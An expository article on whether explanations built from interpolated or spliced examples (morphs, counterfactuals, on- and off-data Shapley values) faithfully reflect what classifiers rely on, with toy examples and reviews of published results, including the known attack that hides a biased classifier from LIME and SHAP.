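# The faithfulness of explanations built from interpolated examples

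## What is an interpolated explanation, and what would make it faithful?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each label it can give, such as "dog" or "cat". Its rules come from training on labelled examples instead of being written by hand, so researchers have devised methods for explaining why a picture got the label it did. Many of these methods construct an interpolated example, a synthetic input that lies between two or more real ones, and either show it to a person or feed it to the classifier. A morph is an ordered series of such inputs that leads from one endpoint to another. A morph can mislead people about what the classifier uses even if it is smooth, realistic and correctly scored.

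Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, trained a network on a database of 25,000 pictures of dogs and cats, until it labelled about 95% of the test pictures correctly. They then ran it on a strip of eight images in which a dog turns into a cat, and at each step they recorded the network's probability for "dog" and for "cat". The dog score was high for the images that look like dogs, the cat score was high for those that look like cats, and the two curves crossed in between. (The strip belonged to a loop of 28 images that went on to a second cat, then a second dog, then back to the start.)

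The ears, muzzle and fur change along such a strip as the score changes, so a viewer may conclude that the network uses these features to tell cats from dogs. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal wanted instead to compare the network with how humans perceive categories, so they also measured how much the activity in each layer shifted from one image to the next. In the early layers, the biggest shift came where a tongue sticks out of the mouth, which is also where the pixels change most. The tongue did not affect the upper layers, which are closest to the decision, and had no visible bearing on the label.

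### Scores, boundaries and the data manifold

Most classifiers scale their scores to add up to one and assign the label with the highest score. The inputs that get label *y* form the decision region of *y*, which *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) writes as $\{x : f(x) = y\}$. Two regions are separated by a decision boundary, where their labels tie for the highest score. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) computed exact points on such boundaries in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*.

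A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of roughly 200,000 numbers, and almost every setting of those numbers produces static. Real photographs occupy a thin, usually curved region of the space of all possible images. This region is called the data manifold, and an input outside it is "off the data". To move around near the manifold, researchers use a network's latent space, the space of internal vectors in which the network represents its inputs. A latent vector may have 64 or 512 entries instead of 200,000. A generator is a separately trained network that turns latent vectors into pictures, and an encoder turns pictures into latent vectors.

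The true data manifold is unknown, so people tend to use the generator as a substitute. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of defining the "data manifold" as the set of everything the generator can output. This is mathematically convenient, but it describes the generator rather than the world. If the generator cannot produce an image of a three-legged cat, then three-legged cats are off the manifold, even though they exist.

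### Three ways to construct an in-between example

Take two real inputs *a* and *b*, and let *t* run from 0 to 1. The simplest construction is the pixel blend:

$$x(t) = (1-t)\,a + t\,b$$

Halfway along a straight line between two images in pixel space is a double exposure, which is why Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal rejected this method for their strips. It is still useful for probing a classifier. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew such lines between small photographs of ships and planes and plotted the classifier's score along them. Most of the lines crossed the decision boundary once. But when they joined pairs of ships that the network had classified correctly, 11% of the lines left the ship region on the way, so the network classified some blends of two ships as planes. *Using Wavelets to Analyze Similarities in Image-Classification Datasets* (2020) also reports, for standard networks and more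 classes, that the output leaves the class and comes back between dissimilar images with the same label.

Whether an image counts as "close to the data" depends on the model used to measure it, and models have disagreed even about double exposures, which may seem obviously unlike real photographs. Fetaya and colleagues found that the density models they examined, which estimate how probable an image is, assigned higher likelihood to blends of two photographs than to the originals. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) repeated the test with a newer kind of model, which generally assigned the blends lower likelihood.

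A decoded latent blend does the averaging in latent space. With an encoder *E* and a generator *G*, set $z_a = E(a)$ and $z_b = E(b)$, and then

$$x(t) = G\big((1-t)\,z_a + t\,z_b\big)$$

The results look far more like single objects, although this is not guaranteed. Zaher and colleagues found ambiguous classes, unnatural warping and deformed textures around the middle of straight latent paths between animals. The endpoints are also approximate, since $G(E(a)) \approx a$ (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025, *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*). At *t* = 0 the strip shows the generator's reconstruction of the photograph, and the photograph itself may not appear at all.

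Some methods drop the second endpoint and use the classifier's score to guide the changes. Goldwasser and Hooker start from one image and repeatedly adjust its latent vector to raise the desired score. In their example, a classifier had misread a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the probability of "6" rose step by step as the stroke at the top left grew longer. Progressive exaggeration, a method that *DISSECT* (2021) uses as a baseline, trains a generator that takes the requested score as an input and is penalised for any gap between that score and the one the classifier returns. Because the generator is trained to produce a steady rise in the score, seeing one in the resulting strip of images is poor evidence that the classifier responds steadily to anything in nature. The method also finds only one pathway from label to label, and there may be others.

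The third construction, the splice, averages nothing. It takes some features from *b* and the rest from *a*:

$$x = m \odot b + (1-m) \odot a$$

Here *m* is a list of ones and zeros, one per feature, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines the same operation for tables of data and gives a toy classifier that suggests an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. The classifier suggests "cinema" for a freezing day and a friend who likes reading, and also for a mild day and a friend who likes skiing. Combining the temperature from the first example with the activity from the second gives a freezing day and a friend who likes skiing, for which the classifier suggests "mountain". The combined example therefore has a different label from the one its two sources share, much as with the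 ships.

### What a viewer may take a morph to show

A person may draw at least three different claims from a strip of pictures with scores underneath. The *output claim* is that the model returns this score for this synthetic picture. The *reliance claim* is that the model uses these features to tell real cats from real dogs. The *origin claim* is that the model behaves this way because of particular training examples.

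The output claim is cheap to establish, since anyone with access to the model can run it. Even so, it covers only the inputs somebody ran. Eight images are eight points on a line, and what happens between them is a guess unless one knows how fast the score can change. (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary use a bound on exactly that rate to decide how finely to cut the line.)

A true claim about a classifier's output does not by itself establish which features the classifier relies on. For example, describe each animal by two numbers, ear shape *u* and muzzle length *v*, both scaled so that a typical dog has 0 and a typical cat has 1. Suppose that the two always vary together in real animals, and that three classifiers compute their cat scores as *u*, *v* and (*u* + *v*)/2. The morph from dog (0, 0) to cat (1, 1) passes through the points (*t*, *t*), where all three classifiers return the score *t*. The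 output claim is therefore true at each step for each classifier, and all three produce the same strip of images and scores, even though the first uses only the ears, the second only the muzzle, and the third both. A splice with a cat's ears and a dog's muzzle, (1, 0), does distinguish them, because they score it 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. However, no such animal exists, so the splice tests the classifiers on an input outside the real data.

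*Bayes-TrEx* (2020) shows a strip of generated clothing pictures in eleven columns, in which the T-shirt score falls from 1.0 to 0.0 by tenths while the trousers score rises. It infers that two legs are important for the label "trousers", because legs appear even in pictures that score 0.9 for T-shirt. Legs may be important, but most of the in-between pictures have both short sleeves and two legs, so no column isolates the effect of the legs. A picture with two legs that still scores 0.9 for T-shirt could just as well suggest that legs matter little.

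In the toy outing classifier, changing the activity from reading to skiing on a freezing day moves the output from "cinema" to "mountain", but the same change on a mild day does not affect the output. Amgoud and Cooper therefore distinguish *weak validity*, where the new values change the label of the input being explained, from *strong validity*, where no input with those values gets the old label. A morph that ends in a changed label establishes only weak validity.

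On the origin claim, *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) distinguishes feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the parts of the input, from instance attribution, which measures how much each training example influenced the prediction. A morph does neither by itself. In the dog and cat strips, the images came from a generator trained on a completely different database from the classifier's, so the classifier learned from none of the in-between animals.

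### Four properties that come apart

Someone might ask what would make a classifier label a certain dog "cat" and get a single picture as the answer. That picture can be good in four separate ways. All photographs in the table come from outside the training set unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Property | Meaning | A picture that has this property and lacks the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model gives the synthetic example the intended label | The dog plus noise too faint to see, which the model labels "cat" |
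| Plausibility | The example resembles real data of its class | A lovely generated cat, which the model labels "dog" |
| Faithfulness | The explanation accurately reflects what the model computes and relies on | The dog with a cat's ears crudely pasted on; the score does not move, which correctly shows that this swap of ears does not matter here |
| Grounding | A traceable link leads from the explanation to actual training examples | A double exposure of a training dog and a training cat, with file names, which the model labels "dog" |

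Grounding an explanation in two named files lets a reader trace where the pixels came from, but it does not establish that the model learned anything in particular from those files.

Validity and plausibility are easy to measure, and measurements at scale show that a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Zaher and colleagues compared five methods for producing counterfactuals, which are changed versions of an input that the model labels differently. On animal photographs, an older method, REVISE, changed the label most often, 98% of the time. It also had the worst semantic margin, −0.48, meaning that its pictures mostly didn't resemble real examples of the target class. Their own method changed the label 95% of the time, with a margin of +0.74. They list the margin under "faithfulness", but it depends on features from a separate, specially hardened network, and in the table's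 terms it measures plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make the standard argument for keeping faithfulness separate from everything else in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They write about language models and use "plausible" to mean convincing to people, which is broader than looking like real data (though a realistic picture surely helps to convince). Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, yet every highlight would be false as a description of the model. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not include human judgement of an explanation's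 quality, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would not have needed it.

A plausible explanation can also be faithful. Lu and Ma tested rankings of important words by erasing the top-ranked words and checking how the prediction changed. On one set of news posts, a ranking by Shapley values (which average a word's effect over many combinations of other words) scored 0.89 on a scale where higher is better. Integrated gradients, which sum the model's sensitivity along a path of blended inputs, scored 0.22. GPT-4, standing in for a human expert and seeing only the text and its label, scored 0.58. A plausible guess can therefore identify the words that affect a prediction better than a formal method does, but only the erasure test could show that this guess was good.

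Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is impossible for an explanation simpler than the model, because it must leave something out, so they ask for faithfulness to be graded rather than judged as all or nothing. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) shows that even a modest requirement may have to be defined around a particular input, using a one-feature classifier with the score $1/(1+e^{-x^2})$. The score is about 0.56 at *x* = −0.5, 0.5 at 0, and about 0.73 at 1. Someone who saw only the two ends of a morph from −0.5 to 1 would report that raising *x* raises the score, but at the starting input a small increase in *x* lowers it.

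### One word for three things, and a definition that leaves out the model

The literature uses "fidelity" in three senses. Jacovi and Goldberg list it as a synonym for faithfulness, but later use it for how often a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the explained one, gives the same label. Matching labels is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness. Potyka and colleagues describe a credit model that has learned to give everyone from one ethnic group a low score. If most people in that group also have low incomes, a surrogate that uses only income can reproduce the scores well, but the explanation will omit the bias. Elsewhere, "fidelity" means agreement with the data distribution. From here on, it means only fidelity to the model.

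The data-distribution sense comes from Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, who offer a probabilistic definition of a counterfactual. For an original input *x*\*, a synthetic input $\hat{x}$ and a target label *τ*, it has three conditions:

1. Closeness: $d(\hat{x}, x^*) \le \delta$ for some chosen distance *d* and threshold *δ*.
2. Validity: the classifier gives *τ* a higher probability at $\hat{x}$ than any other label.
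3. Closeness to the data: $p_{\text{data}}(\hat{x}) \ge \epsilon$.

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. Its definition here is the same as that of a counterfactual explanation, except that the last condition becomes $p_{\text{data}}(\hat{x}) \le \epsilon$, so the altered input must be unlikely under the data distribution. This distinction goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning in 2017 and wanted them to come from a "possible world".

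This is a clear and usable way to tell an explanation from an attack, but it depends on a single criterion, how likely the new picture is under $p_{\text{data}}$. Nobody knows $p_{\text{data}}$, so Vaeth and colleagues substitute a generative model's estimate and measure how many extra bits it would take to encode the new picture. On celebrity faces, the measure clearly separates counterfactuals, at −0.4 bits per dimension, from adversarial examples, at +1.1. On their own synthetic pictures of sports balls, it barely separates them, with averages over sets of 16 of +0.3 for counterfactuals (standard deviation 0.4) and +0.4 for adversarial examples.

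Others doubt that distance from the data could separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples, even if it were measured perfectly. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in the meaning of the change. Zaher and colleagues agree that distance is not enough, because some adversarial examples lie on the manifold and would count as counterfactuals under the 2024 definition. Some researchers therefore require a "justified" counterfactual, one connected to a real training example by an unbroken path of inputs with the same label. Others would replace $p_{\text{data}}$ with the explained model's own distribution.

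The larger omission concerns the classifier, which the definition uses only to check validity, meaning which label scores highest at one point. Suppose each of the three classifiers for ears and muzzles answers "cat" when its score exceeds 0.5. We start from the dog at (0, 0), with a distance threshold loose enough to reach the typical cat at (1, 1). That cat is realistic and all three classifiers label it correctly, so it is a counterfactual for all three. The definition therefore gives the same explanation for a model that uses only ears and a model that ignores them.

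## Why can a blend of two real examples mislead about a model?

A morph from dog to cat produces the same sequence of scores for a classifier that uses only ears, one that uses only muzzles, and one that uses both, so the scores can't show which of these features a classifier uses. Conversely, a morph between two real inputs can make two models look different even if they give identical scores to every real input.

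### Two models that agree on all the data

Suppose that every real input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$ on the unit circle, so that $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. The circle is then the data manifold, a curve in an otherwise empty plane. Take two real examples, *A* = (1, 0) and *B* = (0, 1), and two models. Both assign *A*'s class to negative scores and *B*'s class to positive ones:

$$f(x) = x_2 - x_1$$

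$$g(x) = x_2 - x_1 + 10\,(1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2)^2$$

On the circle the bracket is zero, so *f* and *g* return the same score. Their gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each input changes, also agree there, because the gradient of the extra term, $-40\,(1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2)\,(x_1, x_2)$, is zero on the circle. So *f* and *g* would give identical results on any test set drawn from the circle, and an explanation method that uses only scores and gradients at real inputs could not distinguish them.

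The blends of the two examples are the points $(1-t,\ t)$ on the straight line from *A* to *B*. At each point, *f* returns $2t - 1$ and *g* returns $2t - 1 + 40\,t^2(1-t)^2$.

| *t* | Point | Score of *f* | Score of *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | −0.8 | −0.48 |
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | −0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 | 1.91 |
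| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Along the circle, where the real inputs lie, *f* and *g* both change class exactly halfway between *A* and *B*. Along the blend, *f* changes class at *t* = 0.5, but *g* changes at about *t* = 0.16. Someone who saw only *g*'s strip would wrongly conclude that *A* is a borderline case, since a small push towards *B* changes its label. They might also mistake the midpoint for an ideal example of *B*'s class, because its score of 2.5 is far above *B*'s own score and above 1.41, the highest score any real input can get.

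Both strips are accurate in that *g* does return 2.5 at (0.5, 0.5). But *A* and *B* being real doesn't make the points between them informative about how either model sorts real inputs.

The circle is one case of a general problem that Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) describe in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. If a dataset has *n* features that vary in only *d* independent ways, the features satisfy *n* − *d* constraints, each an expression that equals zero on every real input. For the circle, the expression is $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$. Any of these expressions can be added to any of the model's *n* inputs, which gives *n*(*n* − *d*) independent ways to alter the model without changing its scores on the data. If a latent vector with 512 entries perfectly captured an image of 200,000 numbers, there would be about 40 billion such ways.

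### How often do trained classifiers do this?

The model *g* is contrived, so ordinary training might not produce anything like its bump. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) reports an early measurement. The paper examines counterfactuals whose label is an accident of the classifier, which can happen because a classifier must label every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. It illustrates this with two classifiers of iris flowers, each given two measurements per flower and each 78% accurate. One, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), put a small square of one class inside the territory of another, though the square contained no training examples of the class it was assigned. The other, a support vector machine, which draws smoother boundaries, gave a questionable label to a far corner where there were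 no flowers.

A method that searches for the nearest input with a different label may well land in such a pocket. Laugel and colleagues therefore ask for a path back to the data. They call a counterfactual *e* *justified* by a training example *a* if the classifier *c* labels *a* correctly and there is a continuous path $\gamma$ with

$$\gamma(0) = a, \qquad \gamma(1) = e, \qquad c(\gamma(s)) = c(e) \ \text{ for every } s \in [0, 1].$$

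In other words, one can travel from the real example to the synthetic one without crossing a decision boundary. The path need not be straight. A computer cannot check infinitely many points, so in practice an ε-chain replaces the path. An ε-chain is a finite sequence of inputs from *e* to *a* in which every step is shorter than ε and every input has the same label.

Their test takes an input *x* and looks for unjustified counterfactuals around it:

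1. Find the training example nearest to *x* that the classifier correctly puts in another class, and draw a ball around *x* that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points evenly from the ball, run the classifier on them, and keep those that get the same label as that training example. Each one is a possible counterfactual for *x*.
3. Link every pair of kept points that lie within ε of each other. Any point that is linked to the training example, directly or through others, is justified.
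4. For each group of points left over, search outwards in shells, to the next-nearest training example and then the next, until the group joins a real example or stops growing. The groups that never join one are unjustified.

If ε is too large, a chain can jump across a boundary, and if there are too few samples, the test can miss a small pocket. Laugel and colleagues set ε to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour. They ran the test on four datasets, using two classifiers on one of them. In a follow-up, they checked what three published counterfactual methods produced for inputs where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

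| Data and classifier | Inputs with any unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified | Justified outputs of the three methods, in risky neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63–70% |
| Two interlocking half-moons, random forest | 37% | 7% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16% | 84–100% |
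| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6% | 93–100% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 27% | 94–98% |

A single bad sample is enough for an input to count towards the figures in the second column, which sound the most alarming (29% to 81%). The average shares are more informative, and they are much lower. (The iris average is hard to reconcile with the follow-up, which required iris flowers with a share above 25%.) The last column is more reassuring still. In these neighbourhoods, a counterfactual picked at random from the ball would be justified at most 75% of the time. On the recidivism data, all three methods produced justified counterfactuals at least 94% of the time. On the iris flowers, two of them did so only 63% of the time, no better than a random pick might have done.

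Laugel and colleagues suggest that the methods differ because one of the three seeks the input with the highest confidence within a given distance, so it tends to go deeper into the other class, away from small pockets. The risk also depends on the classifier. On the same housing data, more than twice as many inputs were at risk with the random forest as with the support vector machine. Some classifiers cannot have unjustified counterfactuals, including logistic regression, which divides the space with a single flat boundary, and a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example.

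All of this concerns small tables of data. Sampling a ball thoroughly is feasible with two features but not with 200,000, and Laugel and colleagues left high-dimensional data to later work. Their definition may also find few unjustified examples in large image classifiers. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* argues that the inputs sharing a label form one connected region. If that region contains a correctly labelled training image, then everything in it is justified, however strange it looks. The straight lines between two ships that passed through "plane" are not evidence against this, because the definition also allows paths that curve around other regions.

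### A path to the data is not enough

In the circle example, *g* returns 0.42 at (0.8, 0.2) and so assigns *B*'s class, while *f* returns −0.6 and assigns *A*'s. *g*'s score stays positive along the straight line from that point to *B*, which is a real example with the right label. The misleading point is therefore a justified counterfactual for *A* under *g*, even though the flip happens in a region with nothing resembling a real input.

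A search for the nearest counterfactual does even worse. A step of about 0.16 from *A* towards the centre of the circle changes *g*'s label, while the shortest step that changes *f*'s label is 0.71. These distances would make *A* look fragile under *g* and secure under *f*, although the two models agree about *A* and all of its real neighbours. *g*'s counterfactual is again justified, because a path continues from it through the centre, where *g* returns 10, to *B* without leaving the class.

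So connectedness cannot be sufficient. Laugel and colleagues also came to suspect this, and they mention ongoing experiments suggesting that adversarial examples satisfy their definition too.

*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, a companion workshop paper by Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), adds a separate requirement of proximity. Proximity is measured as the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly labelled training example of its class, divided by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbour in the class. A ratio near 1 means that the counterfactual is about as close to the data as the data points are to each other. In one iris example, two methods produced counterfactuals with ratios of 0.82 and 12.98. On the circle, if the training examples are 0.01 apart, the flipped point at (0.8, 0.2) has a ratio of about 50, so this criterion would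 reject it.

A counterfactual can be close to real examples without being connected to them, because a stray region can lie right beside real examples. When Laugel and colleagues deliberately chose settings for a support vector machine that would create small stray regions, 17.8% of the counterfactuals had no path to the data. Checking either proximity or connectedness requires access to the training data, and someone with that access might show the reader a real example instead of a synthetic one.

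### Behaviour off the data is still the model's behaviour

A good objection to the argument so far is that the model is a function with values at blended inputs, so an explanation that gives those values correctly is true of the model. On this view, a bump in *g* should not count for less because no real input falls on it.

In *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) argue against the justification requirement by distinguishing between explaining the trained model and explaining the phenomenon it is meant to capture, such as which borrowers repay their loans. They accept that a counterfactual unconnected to real examples usually explains the phenomenon poorly. It can still be valuable because it can explain the model's behaviour.

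This seems right, and for some purposes the blend is a proper test. An engineer who worries about faulty sensors or doctored inputs needs to know that *g* returns 2.5 at the midpoint, and a method confined to the circle would miss that fault.

Most people who look at a morph, however, want to know how the model sorts the inputs it will actually receive, which is only part of its behaviour. The midpoint doesn't help them, because *f* and *g* sort those inputs identically yet differ by 2.5 at the midpoint. Off-data behaviour is worth explaining, as the objection shows, but this doesn't justify drawing conclusions about real cases from the middle of a morph.

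### Splices and Shapley values

The same disagreement has run for years, with sharper mathematics, in the literature on Shapley values. These are a kind of attribution that Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games inspired. Imagine that the features of an input arrive one at a time in random order, and that each feature gets credit for the change in the model's expected output when it arrives. The Shapley value of feature *i* is its average credit over all orders:

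$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is a set that has already arrived, and *v*(*S*) is the output that one would expect from the features in *S* alone. The trouble is in *v*. A model cannot run on half an input, so something has to fill in the missing features, and there are two common ways to do that:

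$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S,\ x'_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\big]$$

The off-data version keeps the features in *S*, takes the rest from another example in the dataset, and averages over many such examples, so every input it constructs is a splice of two examples. The on-data version averages only over inputs that could really occur with those values of *S*. The two versions agree if the features are independent of each other. Otherwise, the off-data version runs the model on combinations such as a cat's ears with a dog's muzzle.

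Splices, like blends, are made from real examples but may fall in regions where the data don't constrain the model's behavior.

### Hiding a bias where no real person is

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) developed an attack based on this worry. SHAP is a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, and the version they attacked relies on splices. LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear surrogate to the model's outputs for those copies.

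The attack is designed for someone who wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier and has to get it past a regulator who uses these tools. Slack and colleagues built the classifier from three parts. The first was a biased rule that decided on race alone (or on sex, for a dataset of German loan applicants). The second was a harmless rule that used a feature unrelated to race. The third was a detector trained to tell real records from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP produce. The classifier applied the biased rule to records the detector labeled real and the harmless rule to those it labeled synthetic.

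They tried this on records of criminal defendants, on crime statistics for American communities, and on the German loans. The real records got the biased decisions, while the explanations mostly pointed to the harmless feature. They fooled SHAP less completely than LIME, partly because SHAP's scores have to add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread credit over several features. The version aimed at SHAP also reproduced the biased rule less exactly on real records than the version aimed at LIME did.

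They repeated the attack with detectors of varying accuracy. When the detector could not tell altered copies from real records, the attack failed, and both methods correctly reported race as the most important feature. The attack therefore depended on a detectable difference between the synthetic inputs and the data, which makes this result especially relevant to blends.

The classifier in this attack is a deliberately built version of *g*, which matches the biased rule on the data and does something else everywhere off it. A malicious developer is a special case, and the attack gives little evidence of how often SHAP is misled by models built without intent to deceive.

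(Nor does a bias need synthetic inputs to stay hidden. Asher and colleagues describe a bank that tells a woman earning €50,000 that she would have got her loan on €100,000. That can be true while it is also true that a man on €50,000 would have got one.)

### The case for staying on the data

Frye and colleagues argue that off-data scores go wrong even without an attacker. Their clearest demonstration uses artificial data with 20 features. In a normal record, all 20 are noisy readings of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features reflect the opposite number from the other fifteen. The researchers trained a detector that distinguished outliers from normal records with 100% accuracy, then computed Shapley values for it.

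A correct explanation of an outlier here gives the five largest scores to the first five features. Off-data scores failed to do this in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise, and in two thirds of cases at the highest noise level tested. On-data scores failed far less often. Off-data scores fail because splicing a record of zeros with a record of ones produces a mixed record, which the detector correctly flags as an outlier. The explanation method was therefore averaging over outliers it had created from ordinary records.

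They also repeated the bias-hiding experiment on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The second network made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of people, but its off-data score for sex fell to zero, while the two networks' on-data scores were similar. This is a strong argument against relying on the off-data score if one cares about the decisions that real people get, because those decisions had hardly changed.

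*shapr* (2025), which presents a package for computing on-data Shapley values, also holds that a model's output has little practical relevance at implausible combinations of features that were absent from its training data.

### The reply: credit for features that the model ignores

On-data scores also have an awkward property, which an example with two features can show. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. The model is $f(x) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. What are the Shapley values at the input (1, 1)?

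With no features known, the expected output is 0.5. With both known, it is 1. The two methods agree on this, and also that knowing $x_1 = 1$ makes the expected output 1. They part over what to expect when only $x_2 = 1$ is known. On the data, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output is 1. Off the data, the method splices in a value of $x_1$ from a random example, so the expected output stays at 0.5. Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives:

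$$\text{on the data:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.25$$

$$\text{off the data:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

The on-data method gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses. It would give the same scores to the model $f(x) = x_2$, because the two models give identical outputs on the data. The off-data method distinguishes them by evaluating them on the splices (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data.

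Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that on-data scores can credit features a model does not use, even in ordinary practice. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten available features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. On-data scores also gave credit to the other seven. They point out that, in a dispute about fairness, such scores could make a company's model appear to use a protected feature even though the company had made sure it did not.

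Sundararajan and Najmi also found a practical problem with computing on-data scores directly from a dataset, which involves averaging the model's output over the examples that share the chosen feature values. If nobody else has exactly the same blood pressure as a patient, fixing blood pressure leaves only that patient to average over. When every value is unique, all features get equal scores whatever the model does, and a tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to make every value unique. Averaging over similar patients avoids this, but they found that the scores then depended on how similar the patients had to be.

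Janzing and colleagues give a causal version of the reply, which *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) adopts. They argue that to find out what a feature contributes, one should set it to a value and see how the output changes. The on-data method instead conditions on the value, which also changes the likely values of the other features. In the example above, observing that $x_2 = 1$ gives information about $x_1$, but setting $x_2$ to 1 changes neither $x_1$ nor the output.

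Frye and colleagues accept this but don't consider it a fault. They argue that on-data scores measure how the model depends on the information in each feature, rather than which features appear in its formula. Suppose that $x_2$ is a person's sex and $x_1$ is another feature that always matches it. A model that uses only $x_1$ treats men and women just as differently as a model that uses $x_2$. A score of zero for sex would correctly show that the formula doesn't use $x_2$, but it wouldn't help anyone harmed by the difference in treatment.

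This defence has a drawback. Frye and colleagues also prove that as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its on-data scores come to describe how well each feature predicts the label in the data. They checked this on the task of predicting LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. A single model's on-data scores matched the scores they got by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and measuring how much accuracy each feature added. The on-data scores of a very good model therefore give a lot of information about the data but barely distinguish that model from others that are equally good.

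### Attempts at a compromise

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, keep the splices but weight each one by how probable it is. With *x*′ as a fixed reference input and *p* as the density of the data, their Joint Baseline method uses

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\ x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S,\ x'_{\bar S}).$$

An implausible splice has a density near zero, so the model's output there has little effect on *v*. This definition of *v* is provably the only one that satisfies a proposed list of axioms. One of these, robustness, requires two models to have close values of *v* if they differ substantially only where data are very rare.

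Yeh and colleagues also dispute that on-data scores are safe from manipulation. In practice, nobody can compute $v_{\text{on}}$ exactly for complicated data, so people train a surrogate to estimate it, which someone can tamper with. Using census data, the researchers took a network biased by sex and trained it further to reverse its dependence on sex off the data. Its predictions stayed the same for over 99% of test cases. The off-data scores for sex collapsed, but the on-data scores also fell by more than half, including those from a surrogate the researchers had altered with almost no change in its measured error. The Joint Baseline score for sex barely changed.

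This method's weakness is that it explains the product of the model *f* and the data density *p*, rather than the model itself. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two independent features that follow the standard bell curve, and the model $f(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}$, which uses only $x_1$. The density is proportional to $e^{-x_1^2/2}\,e^{-x_2^2/2}$, so $x_1$ cancels out of the product. As a result, the version of the method that averages over many reference inputs gives $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, a score of zero at every input.

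Results from Yeh and colleagues on photographs fit this criticism. They deleted the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how fast the model's output fell, both alone and multiplied by density. Lower numbers mean a faster fall. Their method did best on the product, at 0.207 against 0.27 for an off-data method, but the off-data method did better on the output alone, at 0.504 against 0.549.

Taufiq and colleagues propose a different compromise, ManifoldShap. It sets features by hand, as the off-data method does, and then discards every splice that falls outside a chosen region *Z* around the data:

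$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in Z\big]$$

The notation *do* marks a value that someone has set rather than observed. If the region *Z* is large, the scores are close to the off-data scores and just as exposed to tampering. Making *Z* small protects against tampering but excludes many of the interventions that would distinguish a feature the model uses from one that merely accompanies it.

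One test of the trade-off used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that uses only the first. Off-data scores always ranked the first feature higher. ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature higher for 4% of inputs, the averaged version of Joint Baseline for about 20%, and the on-data method for more than 30%. When the model was altered outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data, off-data scores ranked the unused feature higher for more than half of the inputs, and ManifoldShap for about 10%.

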